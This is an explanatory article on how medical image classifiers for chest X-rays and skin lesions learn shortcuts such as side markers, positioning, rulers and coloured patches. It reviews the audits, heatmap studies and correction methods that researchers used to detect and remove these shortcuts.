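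However, the generators learn about the data, so they may alter cues that the classifiers ignore. The researchers tested this by giving the altered X-rays to their classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the opposite class. The alterations must therefore include much of what the classifiers used. But the generators changed the lungs, markers and borders together, so this test cannot show which changes mattered.

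The team also found some of the same differences with a much simpler method, averaging all the X-rays in each collection. The four average images differed visibly in their side markers and borders.

### Swapping the side markers

To test the markers separately, the researchers took one positive and one negative X-ray, swapped the patches containing their side markers and ran the network again. They measured the change in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the network's probability of COVID-19.

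As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size and counted how many changed the output in the same direction as the marker did, but by a larger amount. If r of n random patches do so, the p-value is (r + 1)/(n + 1). The last column of the table follows from the published p-values, which are about 0.001 for the first edit and 0.005 for the other two. The third edit is the shoulder test described below.

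| Edit | Change in log odds | Effect on the odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive X-ray with the negative one's marker** | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| **Negative X-ray with the positive one's marker** | +13.85 | Multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| **Negative X-ray with shoulders moved to the top corners** | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 710 | 4 of 1,000 |

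These effects are very large. If the network's initial predicted probability of COVID-19 had been one in a million, the second edit would have raised it to about one in two.

The swap is convincing because it worked in both directions. If the network had only reacted to the visible edge of a pasted patch, there would be no obvious reason for the odds to fall in one image and rise in the other. Replacing random patches also rarely had such an effect.

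However, the p-values apply only to this pair of X-rays and do not measure the average effect over the dataset. The random patches used as a control also rarely contain anything as sharp and bright as a printed letter. A stricter control would swap markers between two negative X-rays. If that hardly changed the output, the original effect would likely be due to the style of marker typical of positive X-rays.

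### Moving the collarbones

The collections differed in where the shoulders appeared, which tended to be at the upper edge of the image in positive X-rays and slightly lower in negative ones. The heatmaps highlighted the collarbones and shoulders only in the positive X-rays. The researchers therefore tested their suspicion that the network was responding to shoulders in the top corners.

The Seattle researchers moved the collarbones and shoulders in a COVID-19-negative X-ray up into the image's upper corners, and the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about 710-fold. The heatmap highlighted that region only after the move. As a control, they put random patches of the same size in the same corners.

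The Frankfurt doctors had interpreted highlighted shoulders as a sign of the patient's age, whereas the relevant property in Seattle was the shoulders' position in the frame. A heatmap can look the same in both cases. The Frankfurt X-rays also came from different sources, so positioning may have contributed there too, and an edit like this one could have tested that.

### Why a good score at another hospital does not clear a model

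The drop on the second dataset revealed cues that did not carry over. DeGrave and colleagues argue that other cues do carry over and can also raise a model's score at the new hospital. For example, if more men than women test positive at both hospitals, a network can score better at both by recognising the patient's sex.

The researchers showed that both datasets contain such cues. Networks they trained to recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the X-rays in one dataset also worked well on the other. Average images indicated that positioning differed between positive and negative X-rays in a similar way in both datasets. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of COVID-19, since the models lost half of it on the new data and some of the rest could come from these shared cues.

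The first part of that argument is sound, but the "minority" is an estimate. The collarbone test shows that a network used positioning. For sex, the researchers showed only that a network can recognise it. They did not measure how much any shared cue added to the external score. They could do so by balancing the external test set for sex, direction and positioning and seeing how much further the score falls.

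In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) showed that networks use such cues when the cues correlate with the diagnosis in the training data. Their networks could recognise sex with an AUC of 0.96 and age with an AUC above 0.90. They then trained a network to detect heart failure on data in which the patients with heart failure were disproportionately over 63. Its AUC was 0.66 on test patients without that imbalance. The AUC rose to 0.84 when they first trained the network on pneumonia cases without the imbalance and then retrained only its last layer to detect heart failure.

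The network's reliance on age was exposed because the link between age and diagnosis did not hold in the test set. The network would have scored better at a hospital where the link held. Jabbour and colleagues note that some links hold widely, such as the higher risk of pneumonia in older people, and that using them may improve a model's overall performance.

DeGrave told the Allen School that a shortcut based on age is "not wrong per se", but that a physician would expect the result to reflect signs of disease in the image. A doctor who has already considered the patient's age might therefore unknowingly count it twice.

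### Ten models trained on British hospital X-rays

The Seattle team recommended that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative X-rays. Before turning to hospital data, Harkness, Hall and colleagues (2021) in Leeds tested three published models trained on COVIDx, a popular compilation of public collections, in *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*. On this three-class task, accuracy was 86% to 88% on COVIDx's own test images and at most 45% on other X-rays. A clinical review of 500 heatmaps found that they often highlighted bones and soft tissue.

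In the follow-up, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, retrained ten published designs on 20,515 X-rays from a national database covering 25 British hospitals. They excluded hospitals in the Leeds area so that they could use Leeds as an independent test. Many of the original papers had reported AUCs above 0.90, but the retrained models scored much lower:

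| Test data | X-rays | AUC across the ten models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **National database, new X-rays** | 824 | 0.63–0.75 | 0.75 |
| **Leeds** | 11,204 | 0.65–0.78 | 0.78 |
| **Granada, Spain** | 852 | 0.59–0.71 | 0.71 |

The models still performed well in Leeds, but according to the Seattle argument, this does not show that they used signs of disease. Harkness and colleagues looked at heatmaps of COVID-19 cases that the best model classified correctly. Grad-CAM consistently highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. A more detailed method also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes, implanted ports and printed annotations.

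The edges of the heart are hard to interpret. Harkness and colleagues list them among the clinically relevant regions but later cite them as evidence of a shortcut, because the heart's outline varies with the direction of the X-rays. Front-to-back X-rays are common when a patient is too ill to stand in the usual position. They made up 83% of the positive training images and 65% of the negative ones. A model that called every front-to-back X-ray positive would have an AUC of (0.83 + 0.35)/2 = 0.59 on data with these proportions, without using the lungs. The best model also produced more false alarms on front-to-back X-rays.

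The Granada results suggest that the model also used signs of disease. All the X-rays there were taken from back to front, so the model could not use direction as a cue. It missed 94% of mild cases, 70% of moderate ones and 33% of severe ones, as one would expect if it responded to visible disease. But tubes and wires might also be more common in sicker patients, and the researchers did not test their effect by editing them out.

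Harkness and colleagues retrained the three best models on X-rays cropped to the area around the lungs. Scores in Leeds fell slightly, and in Granada they rose slightly for two of the models. They suggest that the cropped models had lost useful shortcuts near the edges. But cropping did not remove the problem with X-ray direction, since the cropped version of the best model produced even more false alarms on front-to-back X-rays. It also made more errors on patients with other kinds of pneumonia (51%, compared with 40% uncropped).

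### What a heatmap can establish

A heatmap can show that a model responds to a region that should not matter, and researchers can then test whether it relies on that region. The image edits in the Seattle audit confirmed two such suspicions. It is much harder to use a heatmap to show that a model does not rely on shortcuts, or that a correction has worked.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether better heatmaps go with better performance at other hospitals. They trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart on X-rays from PadChest and the NIH. In the training data, 90% of the sick patients came from PadChest, and in the test data 90% came from the NIH. An ordinary network had an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.93 for one trained and tested without this imbalance. The researchers then tried several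 ways of discouraging networks from using the edges of the image, and measured how well the heatmaps overlapped with the central area:

| Training method | AUC on test data | Overlap of heatmap and central area (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| **Edges scrambled in the training images** | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| **Penalty on gradients at the edges (GradMask)** | 0.74 | 0.50 |
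| **Penalty if scrambling the edges changes the activations** | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| **Penalty of Ross and colleagues** | 0.57 | 0.33 |

The method with the highest AUC improved the heatmaps only slightly, while the one with the best heatmaps raised the AUC by just three points. Differences this small may be due to chance, since results varied considerably between training runs. The mismatch was clearer in a pneumonia test, where penalising changes in the activations raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while the overlap between heatmap and disease fell from 0.05 to 0.02.

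One reason is that some cues have no particular location. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for differences in contrast and sharpness, which affect the whole image. They took 46,894 normal X-rays, changed the sharpness of a random half and trained a network to tell the halves apart. They trained a second network the same way for contrast. Neither had learned anything about COVID-19, yet on COVIDx they separated positive from negative X-rays with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.81. On three collections curated by medical professionals, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

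A COVID-19 model trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on test images from COVIDx and 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three collections. A model trained on positive and negative X-rays from the same hospitals and months scored 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 on other collections. Zhang and colleagues' method can check a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it, but someone must first suspect that contrast or sharpness is a shortcut.

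Heatmaps also give little indication of whether a particular answer is right. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them on patients from NIH and from hospitals in Stanford and Hanoi. They divided the share of each heatmap that lay on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied, so a value of 1 means no concentration on the chest. For their DenseNet-121, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site for both correct and incorrect positive findings.

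They then calculated the chance that a correct positive finding would have a higher value than an incorrect one, and did the same for the network's own confidence. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Test site | Heatmap's concentration on the chest | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **NIH** | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| **Stanford** | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| **Hanoi** | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The heatmaps were informative only in Hanoi, and less so than the network's confidence. When the researchers combined the two measures using NIH data, adding the heatmaps made error detection in Hanoi worse. Their heatmap measure is coarse because it ignores where on the chest the heatmap is brightest. Still, a heatmap on the chest might reassure a doctor, and incorrect findings had one about as often as correct ones.

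Researchers face similar ambiguities with newer models. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues studied a model trained on X-rays and medical text. They attached simple classifiers to successive layers, measured how confident the classifiers became, and saw signs that the model was using differences between two makes of scanner. But the X-rays from one of the scanners also had an R in the corner, so they could not tell whether the cue was the scanner's image noise or the letter. Swapping the markers, as in Seattle, would be one way to find out.

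## Skin lesion images with rulers, ink and coloured patches

Photographs of skin lesions, like X-rays, carry traces of how and where they were taken. Much of the research on automatic skin cancer diagnosis uses the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which consists largely of close-ups taken through a magnifier called a dermatoscope. A common task is to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions such as moles. Many images show a ruler, ink, hair, bubbles in the gel on the skin, a coloured patch or sticking plaster, or dark corners where a round lens did not fill the frame.

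*Skin Deep Unlearning* (Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2022) explains that dermatologists draw on the skin to mark a lesion's location and add a ruler to show its size. If they do so more often when a lesion looks suspicious, ink and rulers will be more common in images of melanoma. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reports that coloured patches appear in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones, probably because particular clinics or studies used them. Some equipment produces dark corners, which can become linked to cancer if the clinics using it supply more of the cancer images.

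Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022), in *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, counted artefacts by hand in 2,000 ISIC images:

| Artefact | In 1,000 benign images | In 1,000 malignant images |
|---|---|---|
| **Frame or dark corners** | 57 | 251 |
| **Ruler** | 211 | 287 |
| **Dense hair** | 110 | 50 |
| **Other (ink, patches, bubbles and so on)** | 201 | 402 |
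| **None** | 269 | 141 |

They also ran an intervention test in which they pasted frames, rulers and hair into 7,530 test images and counted how often a classifier's prediction changed. On average, adding a ruler switched 7.5% of the malignant images to benign and only 0.07% of the benign ones to malignant. Rulers were more common in malignant images, so we would expect the reverse from the counts alone. The effect also varied greatly between the five rulers they tried. Large frames usually shifted the prediction towards malignant and thin frames towards benign.

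Winkler and colleagues had photographs of the same 130 lesions with and without surgical ink markings, and Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei report that the ink made a classifier much worse at recognising harmless lesions. Because each pair shows the same lesion, the difference cannot come from which lesions doctors choose to mark.

### Classifiers that did well with the lesion hidden

Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, tried to find out which cues such classifiers use. The three researchers and a colleague had already trained networks on images in which they had hidden the lesion, and the networks still did much better than guessing. In the new study, they also replaced everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images, so that the background was the same in every picture. The table gives the AUC on test images altered in the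 same way:

| What the network received | Original background | Averaged background |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole image** | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| **Lesion blacked out** | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| **Black box over the lesion** | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| **Black box over at least 70% of the image** | 0.711 | 0.598 |

With most of the image hidden, the network still reached 0.711. Averaging the background removed about half of its advantage over guessing, and much of the remaining advantage may have come from the size and position of the box. The researchers also listed the images that each network represented most similarly. Networks trained on covered lesions grouped images largely by lesion size and position. Dermatologists do consider lesion size, but these photographs do not share a common scale.

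The cues also worked on images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. Networks trained on ISIC images with the large box scored 0.715 on similarly covered images from the Atlas. As in the Seattle audit, a good score on outside data did not show that a network was using signs of the disease.

To identify the cues, Bissoto and colleagues marked seven artefacts by hand in 2,594 ISIC images and 872 Atlas images: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. None correlated strongly with the diagnosis. The networks may have combined many weak cues, but the researchers thought it more likely that the important cues were not on their list. A network could easily detect small differences in equipment or procedure that people might not see.

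Their similarity lists show two more ways a list of named artefacts can fall short. A network trained on whole images grouped them by oval outlines, which could come from dark corners, bubbles, ink or the edge of a large lesion, and did not seem to have a separate category for dark corners. A network trained on covered images grouped those with coloured patches even when the patches were hidden, apparently because of where things sat in the frame. Erasing every patch would leave that trace of them in the images.

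Earlier research had already found all seven artefacts. The networks' scores with the lesion hidden are good evidence that they also used an unknown shortcut, but the study did not identify it. Heatmaps helped little because Grad-CAM's were too coarse and another method did not work with the network's design.

### An attempt to remove seven artefacts at once

Bissoto and colleagues then tried a bias removal method called Learning Not to Learn. The first layers of a network feed one classifier that predicts the diagnosis and seven small ones that each predict an artefact. Each small classifier learns to detect its artefact, but training reverses its gradient before applying it to the shared layers, so those layers change to make the artefact harder to detect.

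To test the result, the researchers built "trap sets", in which the artefacts went with one diagnosis in the training images and with the other in the test images. A network that relies on the artefacts will do badly on the test. The table shows the AUC for a small network, ResNet-18:

| Training | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic images | Atlas, ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
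| **Averaged background** | 0.624 | 0.705 | – |
| **Learning Not to Learn** | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |

The method improved all three scores, but it raised the network's score on the trap test only to the level of random guessing. Averaging the background worked better on that test and slightly worse on the Atlas. Averaging cannot remove hair, bubbles or rulers that lie across the lesion itself.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei object that using seven artefact classifiers at once makes it impossible to tell which helped, and that some may have interfered with others. They tackled ink and rulers separately. They exaggerated the link between ink and melanoma in the training data, applied two removal methods and tested the networks on Winkler's 130 pairs. They report that the bias fell notably. This is a fairer test of the methods, but only for artefacts that someone has already named and labelled.

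### Penalising the importance of coloured patches

Rieger and colleagues concentrated on the coloured patches. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP), penalises a network for giving importance to a chosen group of pixels. It uses an explanation called contextual decomposition, which splits the network's score g(x) into two parts at every layer:

g(x) = β(x) + γ(x)

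Here β is the contribution of the chosen group, such as all the pixels of a patch, and γ is everything else. If a unit adds 3 from the patch and −1 from the rest of the image, its output is 2, with β = 3 and γ = −1. The training loss is

L = − Σᵢ Σ꜀ yᵢ꜀ log f(xᵢ)꜀ + λ Σᵢ Σₛ |β(xᵢ,ₛ) − eᵢ,ₛ|

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, summed over images i and classes c. In the second term, S is a group of pixels in image i, and e is the importance a person thinks the group should have. For a patch, e is zero, so any contribution from the patch raises the loss. λ controls the strength of the second term.

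The penalty from Ross and colleagues, used on the sugar beet leaves, acts on the gradient at each marked input. CDEP acts on the marked pixels as a group, including their interactions. It also needs less memory, because it computes β during the forward pass and does not have to differentiate a gradient. But each type of layer needs its own rule for splitting the score, and *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that this may rule out some designs, such as attention-based networks.

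A program made the masks by dividing each image into regions of similar colour and selecting those that differed clearly from typical white skin. This saved people from drawing masks by hand, but it was possible only because the researchers knew from the start that they were looking for a shortcut based on brightly coloured patches.

The dataset had 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant images. Rieger and colleagues report these averages over three training runs:

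| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| **Ordinary, patched images left out** | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| **Penalty of Ross and colleagues** | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| **CDEP** | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP improved the AUC on images without patches by 0.02, a small gain but larger than the variation between runs. The older penalty may have done poorly partly because memory limits forced the researchers to use small batches and a low learning rate. Friedrich and colleagues later found hardly any difference between the two methods on skin images.

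In the second row of the table, a network that had never trained on a patch also scored 0.93 on all images and 0.88 on those without patches. It could not have learned that patches mean "benign", so the patched images must be easier to classify for some other reason. A higher score on the full test set is therefore not evidence that a network relies on the patches. Pasting patches onto malignant lesions, a combination the dataset lacks, would be a more direct test.

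### Correcting a network along a concept vector

A mask cannot isolate a cue that covers the whole image, such as a colour cast. Anders and colleagues proposed correcting the network's internal activations instead, with a family of methods called class artifact compensation (ClArC). These methods need only a yes-or-no label for whether each image contains the cue.

Suppose the artefact is a ruler. The developer first fits a concept vector from images with and without rulers, as in the zebra example. If a is an image's activations at the chosen layer, the boundary between the two sets comes from the direction v and offset b that minimise

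average of max(0, 1 − t(v · a + b)) + λ‖v‖

where t is +1 for images with a ruler and −1 for the rest. An image adds nothing to the first term if it lies on the correct side of the boundary by a sufficient margin. The direction v, scaled to length 1, is the concept vector for "ruler".

The developer can now remove the ruler signal without retraining. Projective ClArC replaces the activations with

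a′ = a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v

where z is the average activation of images without rulers. This sets the amount of "ruler" in every image to the average for ruler-free images and leaves all perpendicular directions alone.

A simple example is a layer with two activations, the first for the lesion and the second for the ruler. An image has activations (2, 5), the average for images without rulers is (1, 1), and the ruler direction v is (0, 1). The correction changes the image's activations to (2, 1). If the melanoma score is lesion + 2 × ruler, it falls from 12 to 4, and the lesion still contributes 2.

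If the fitted vector is slightly wrong, at (0.6, 0.8), the same formula gives (−0.28, 1.96). Some of the ruler signal remains, and the lesion signal is gone. The researchers call such harm to valid features "collateral damage". It is likely whenever the vector for an artefact points partly towards something medically useful.

Two other versions retrain the network. Augmentative ClArC adds the ruler signal to the activations of randomly chosen images from every class and retrains the later layers, so that rulers no longer predict the diagnosis. It does inside the network what CAIPI's counterexamples do with pictures. A later version, Right Reason ClArC, adds a penalty for sensitivity to the artefact:

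L = (∇f(a) · v)²

Here f is the part of the network after the chosen layer. In the example with v = (0, 1), the score changes by 2 for each unit of "ruler", so the penalty is 4. The penalty is zero when moving along the ruler direction no longer changes the score.

A boundary that separates images with an artefact from images without it may not give the artefact's direction in the activations, because the fit also adjusts for other differences in the data. Another way to estimate the direction is to divide the covariance between activations and labels by the variance of the labels. With yes-or-no labels, this is the average activation with the artefact minus the average without it. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, recommend the boundary for finding images that contain an artefact and the covariance method for correcting the network.

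### The Reveal2Revise cycle

All of these corrections require somebody to find the artefact first. *Reveal to Revise* (2023) sets out a cycle, Reveal2Revise, that includes this search. Developers look for suspicious behaviour, label and locate the artefact behind it, correct the network and evaluate it again, repeating these steps until they find no further weakness. The search can miss artefacts, so the cycle can stop too early. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks on digits, and for each network they gave a fifth of the images in one class a distinctive colour. Clustering the heatmaps gave a clear signal for six networks. It gave none for the network with coloured eights, although that network often mistook other coloured digits for eights.

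Pahde and colleagues extended the cycle in 2025 and applied it to four medical datasets. They searched for unusual groups of images and of neurons, the individual units of a network. In the skin images, clustering ordinary heatmaps isolated the black circle around the microscope's view. Rulers vary in position, and images containing them formed a cluster only when the researchers used relevance from a deeper layer.

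The researchers also inserted one artificial artefact into part of one class in each dataset, so that they could measure the effect of a correction:

| Dataset | Artefacts already in the data | Inserted artefact |
|---|---|---|
| **ISIC 2019, skin lesions** | Melanoma: rulers, bluish tint. Moles: plasters, rulers, white hair, red skin. Benign keratosis: reflections, ink, rulers | Black circle on 20% of melanomas |
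| **HyperKvasir, images of the digestive tract** | Insertion tubes, mostly in images without disease | Timestamp on 10% of diseased images |
| **CheXpert, chest X-rays** | Pacemakers, mostly with enlarged hearts | Extra brightness on 10% of enlarged hearts |
| **PTB-XL, heart recordings** | – | Constant signal in 50% of recordings with a thickened heart muscle |

Artefacts that dominate a class can be harder to spot as outliers. The constant signal was in half of the recordings for its class, so those recordings formed a large, ordinary-looking cluster. A method that summarises each class as a few typical patterns of reasoning revealed the signal.

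After the search, a person picks a few example images and a program fits a concept vector. The program then ranks all the other images by v · a, and people check the highest-ranked ones, correct the labels and refit the vector. For rulers, average precision was 0.92, compared with 0.70 for the best single neuron in the same layer. For pacemakers, it ranged from 0.16 in an early layer to 0.87 in a later one. The highest-ranked images showed rulers and pacemakers that earlier annotators had missed.

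The program also draws masks by tracing the concept's score back to the pixels. The masks matched the timestamps fairly well but covered only the rim of the black circle, which was apparently the part the networks used.

Experts still had to decide whether an unusual cluster was a shortcut or a rare but valid sign of disease, check the ranked images and choose what the network should unlearn. Judging the bluish tint, for example, requires medical knowledge because dermatologists treat some blue areas in a lesion as a sign of melanoma. Pahde and colleagues recommend that developers and medical experts make these decisions together, but they do not report how long the work took or how often inspectors disagreed.

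The corrections were quite effective on ResNet-50, a widely used image network. The table gives accuracy on clean test images, followed by accuracy when every test image contained the inserted artefact:

| Correction | Skin, black circle | Digestive tract, timestamp | X-rays, brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 87%, 28% | 97%, 62% | 81%, 44% |
| **Penalty of Ross and colleagues, exact masks** | 84%, 51% | 97%, 82% | – |
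| **Right Reason ClArC** | 86%, 76% | 97%, 96% | 82%, 79% |
| **Projective ClArC** | 82%, 59% | 83%, 92% | 72%, 76% |
| **Projective ClArC, only where the artefact seems present** | 87%, 60% | 97%, 92% | 81%, 76% |

Right Reason ClArC nearly closed the gap for the timestamp and the brightness, and closed most of it for the black circle. Projection lowered the accuracy of VGG16, an older network, on clean skin images from 85% to 42%. The version that acts only on suspected images largely avoided this drop. Automatic masks worked about as well as exact ones on VGG16 and somewhat worse on ResNet-50. In heart recordings with the constant signal, projection reduced the share of false alarms for thickened heart muscle from 43% to 2%.

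The results were much weaker for a vision transformer, a newer type of network. Right Reason ClArC reduced its measured sensitivity to the black circle's concept vector from 1.47 to 0.00, but accuracy on images with the circle rose only from 27% to 31%. The network must still have been responding to the circle in a way the vector did not capture. Judging a correction by the heatmaps it penalised has the same problem. The researchers could detect it here only because they could add the circle to every test image.

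They could do this because they had inserted the artefact themselves. They give no comparable figures for the real rulers, plasters or pacemakers. Most of these artefacts were already known, and other researchers had published labels for several of them. The bluish tint and the red skin are closer to unknown shortcuts, but the study did not test them by editing images. Each correction dealt with a single inserted artefact, so the results do not show whether a second round would have found the network using something else.

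### Editing a classifier through named concepts

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, built a system that lets a person correct the classifier with a rule such as "do not focus on rulers". The system first clusters Grad-CAM heatmaps together with the images, so the clusters reflect what a cue looks like as well as where it appears. A person then names the clusters and discards those that don't show a clear concept.

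In the combined ISIC 2019 and 2020 images, the researchers labelled clusters as dark corners, dark borders, rulers, hair and air pockets. The clusters indicated that the network often used rulers as a sign that a lesion was benign, whereas Pahde and colleagues found rulers among their network's cues for melanoma. The two groups used different images and networks, so the same artefact may have had a different role in each study.

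For each artefact, the system fits a concept vector from 70 images with it and 70 without. It does the same for 12 medical concepts, such as types of pigmentation, from a dataset that experts had labelled. It then replaces the network's activations h with a score for each concept:

score for concept c = (h · c) / ‖c‖²

A final layer predicts the diagnosis from these 17 scores and produces a logical rule that explains the prediction. If the rule for melanoma includes "dark corners", the user marks that concept as irrelevant. Further training applies the penalty of Ross and colleagues to the concept scores instead of the pixels. Marking the concept once covers the whole dataset, so nobody has to draw a mask for each image.

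To test the corrections, Yan and colleagues assembled ConfDerm, a set of 3,576 real images in five parts. In each part, every training image of one class contains a particular artefact, and the test images break that link. The table gives accuracy averaged over five runs:

| Artefact and class in training | Ordinary network | With concept scores | After the user's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dark corners, melanoma** | 60.9% | 59.4% | 83.2% |
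| **Dark borders, benign** | 72.1% | 73.4% | 75.9% |
| **Rulers, benign** | 77.9% | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| **Hair, benign** | 64.3% | 64.3% | 74.9% |
| **Air pockets, melanoma** | 60.6% | 60.4% | 62.2% |

Adding concept-based explanations to the network did not improve its accuracy, but adding the user's rule did. For dark corners, the share of melanomas the network detected rose from 23% to 85%. For rulers, the gain was well within the variation between runs. The researchers also made a classifier ignore the concept "dark skin", which raised its AUC on patients with dark skin from 0.58 to 0.60.

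The search was open in the sense that the clustering step did not use artefact labels. But earlier studies had described dark corners, rulers and hair in these datasets, and a person who knows those studies will easily recognise them in a cluster. In the ConfDerm tests, the researchers knew the shortcut because they had chosen the artefact for each part and written the matching rule.

A user can also remove only concepts that have a name and a score. If a network used a difference between two cameras that nobody had recognised in a cluster, that difference would not appear in the rule. It could still partly affect the diagnosis through the other scores, because a vector fitted to "pigmentation" may also respond to the camera. The diagnosis would then seem to the user to depend on pigmentation alone.

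## Generated images shown to physicians

One way to find a cue that nobody has named is to alter a photograph until the classifier's prediction changes, then ask physicians to describe what is different. They can report differences that nobody listed in advance, including changes in colour or texture across the whole image.

### How to generate a counterfactual image

A counterfactual image has to change the classifier's answer, stay close to the original and look realistic. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, build on a method called DiME, which minimises a weighted sum:

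L = λ₁ × (error on the target answer) + λ₂ × (difference in pixels) + λ₃ × (difference in visual features)

The first term is small when the classifier gives the desired answer. The other two keep the new image close to the original, both pixel by pixel and in the patterns that an image network extracts.

No term in this sum makes the image realistic. Delzer and Bender explain that a network's answer can also flip after a noise-like change that people can barely see. The changed image is called an adversarial example, and viewers can't learn anything from it about the cues the network uses. To avoid such images, researchers use a generative model that has learned what real images look like.

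DiME uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Adding noise to an image x gives

xₜ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

where ε is random noise and a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original survives. The model estimates the noise, and solving the equation for x then gives an estimate of the clean image. Take a pixel with a brightness of 0.5, with a = 0.64 and noise of 1. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the model estimates the noise at 0.9, the restored value is (1.0 − 0.54)/0.8 = 0.575.

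To make a counterfactual, the program adds noise to the photograph and then removes it in many small steps, nudging the image at each step to lower L. The denoising keeps the image close to what the model learned from real photographs, while the nudges move the classifier towards the new answer. DiME runs a full denoising at every step to get a clean image for the classifier. Weng and colleagues use the quick estimate instead, which makes their version about 20 times faster. They also limit the changes to the regions where the estimate differs most from the original.

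A pair of counterfactual images can show whether a classifier responded to a mole's colour, border or texture, whereas a heatmap would only highlight the mole.

### Five skin cancer classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used this method to audit five skin cancer classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a preprint from May 2023. Three of the five researchers had carried out the Seattle X-ray audit. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the study that December as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

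DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic model whose developers reported "dermatologist-level" performance. ModelDerm 2018 is an early version of a classifier later approved for use in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are phone apps, and SIIM-ISIC is a smaller copy of the winning entry in a 2020 competition. None of the five could satisfactorily tell melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it on 282 photographs that were new to all of them.

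The researchers trained a separate image generator for each classifier and each of two image types, dermoscopic close-ups and ordinary photographs. Each of the ten generators took between a week and a month to train. A generator G receives a photograph x and a target c from 0 to 9, which stands for one of ten ranges of the classifier's output f. Training pushes it to meet three conditions:

- A discriminator network cannot tell G(x, c) from a real photograph.
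- The output f(G(x, c)) is close to c/10 + 0.05, the middle of the target range.
- Converting the altered image back to its original range roughly restores the original photograph.

The target output is 0.95 when c = 9 and 0.05 when c = 0, so the generator can produce a "malignant" and a "benign" version of the same lesion.

In an earlier form of this method, the discriminator compared each generated image only with real photographs for which the classifier gave the same output. If hair was common in the photographs labeled benign by the classifier, the generator might have added hair to its benign versions even if hair did not affect the classifier's output. The generators in the Seattle X-ray audit had a similar weakness. DeGrave and colleagues therefore compared the generated images with all real photographs, so training rewards the generator less for changing features that do not affect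 the classifier's output.

The researchers discarded pairs whose two versions did not receive opposite answers, and dermatologists rejected images with visible flaws. A photograph stayed in the study only if it passed for all five classifiers. This left 100 dermoscopic images and 92 ordinary photographs, or 960 pairs across the five classifiers.

Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, examined the pairs independently. They did not know which classifier a pair belonged to or which image it had called malignant. For each pair, they chose the image more likely to show a melanoma and recorded the differences. They typed their own descriptions for the first 100 pairs. The researchers then turned these descriptions into a list of options and kept a text field for anything new. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so 960 would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

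These were some of the differences they recorded most often:

| Difference | Effect on the classifiers | Use by dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| **Darker lesion** | Towards melanoma, except ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Recognised sign |
| **More colours in the lesion** | Usually towards melanoma | Recognised sign |
| **Brown spots on the surrounding skin** | Either way, depending on the classifier | In no melanoma guidelines, but may show sun damage |
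| **Hair on the surrounding skin** | Usually towards benign in dermoscopic images | No established use |
| **Pinker skin** | Towards benign for DeepDerm, towards melanoma for Scanoma | No established use |
| **Darker surrounding skin, in ordinary photographs** | Towards melanoma | No established use |

For every classifier, the dermatologists noted a difference in lesion darkness in most pairs. ModelDerm had never trained on dermoscopic images, which plausibly explains its exception. The classifiers differed most in how they used the surrounding skin. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which version looked malignant, although other classifiers were more accurate.

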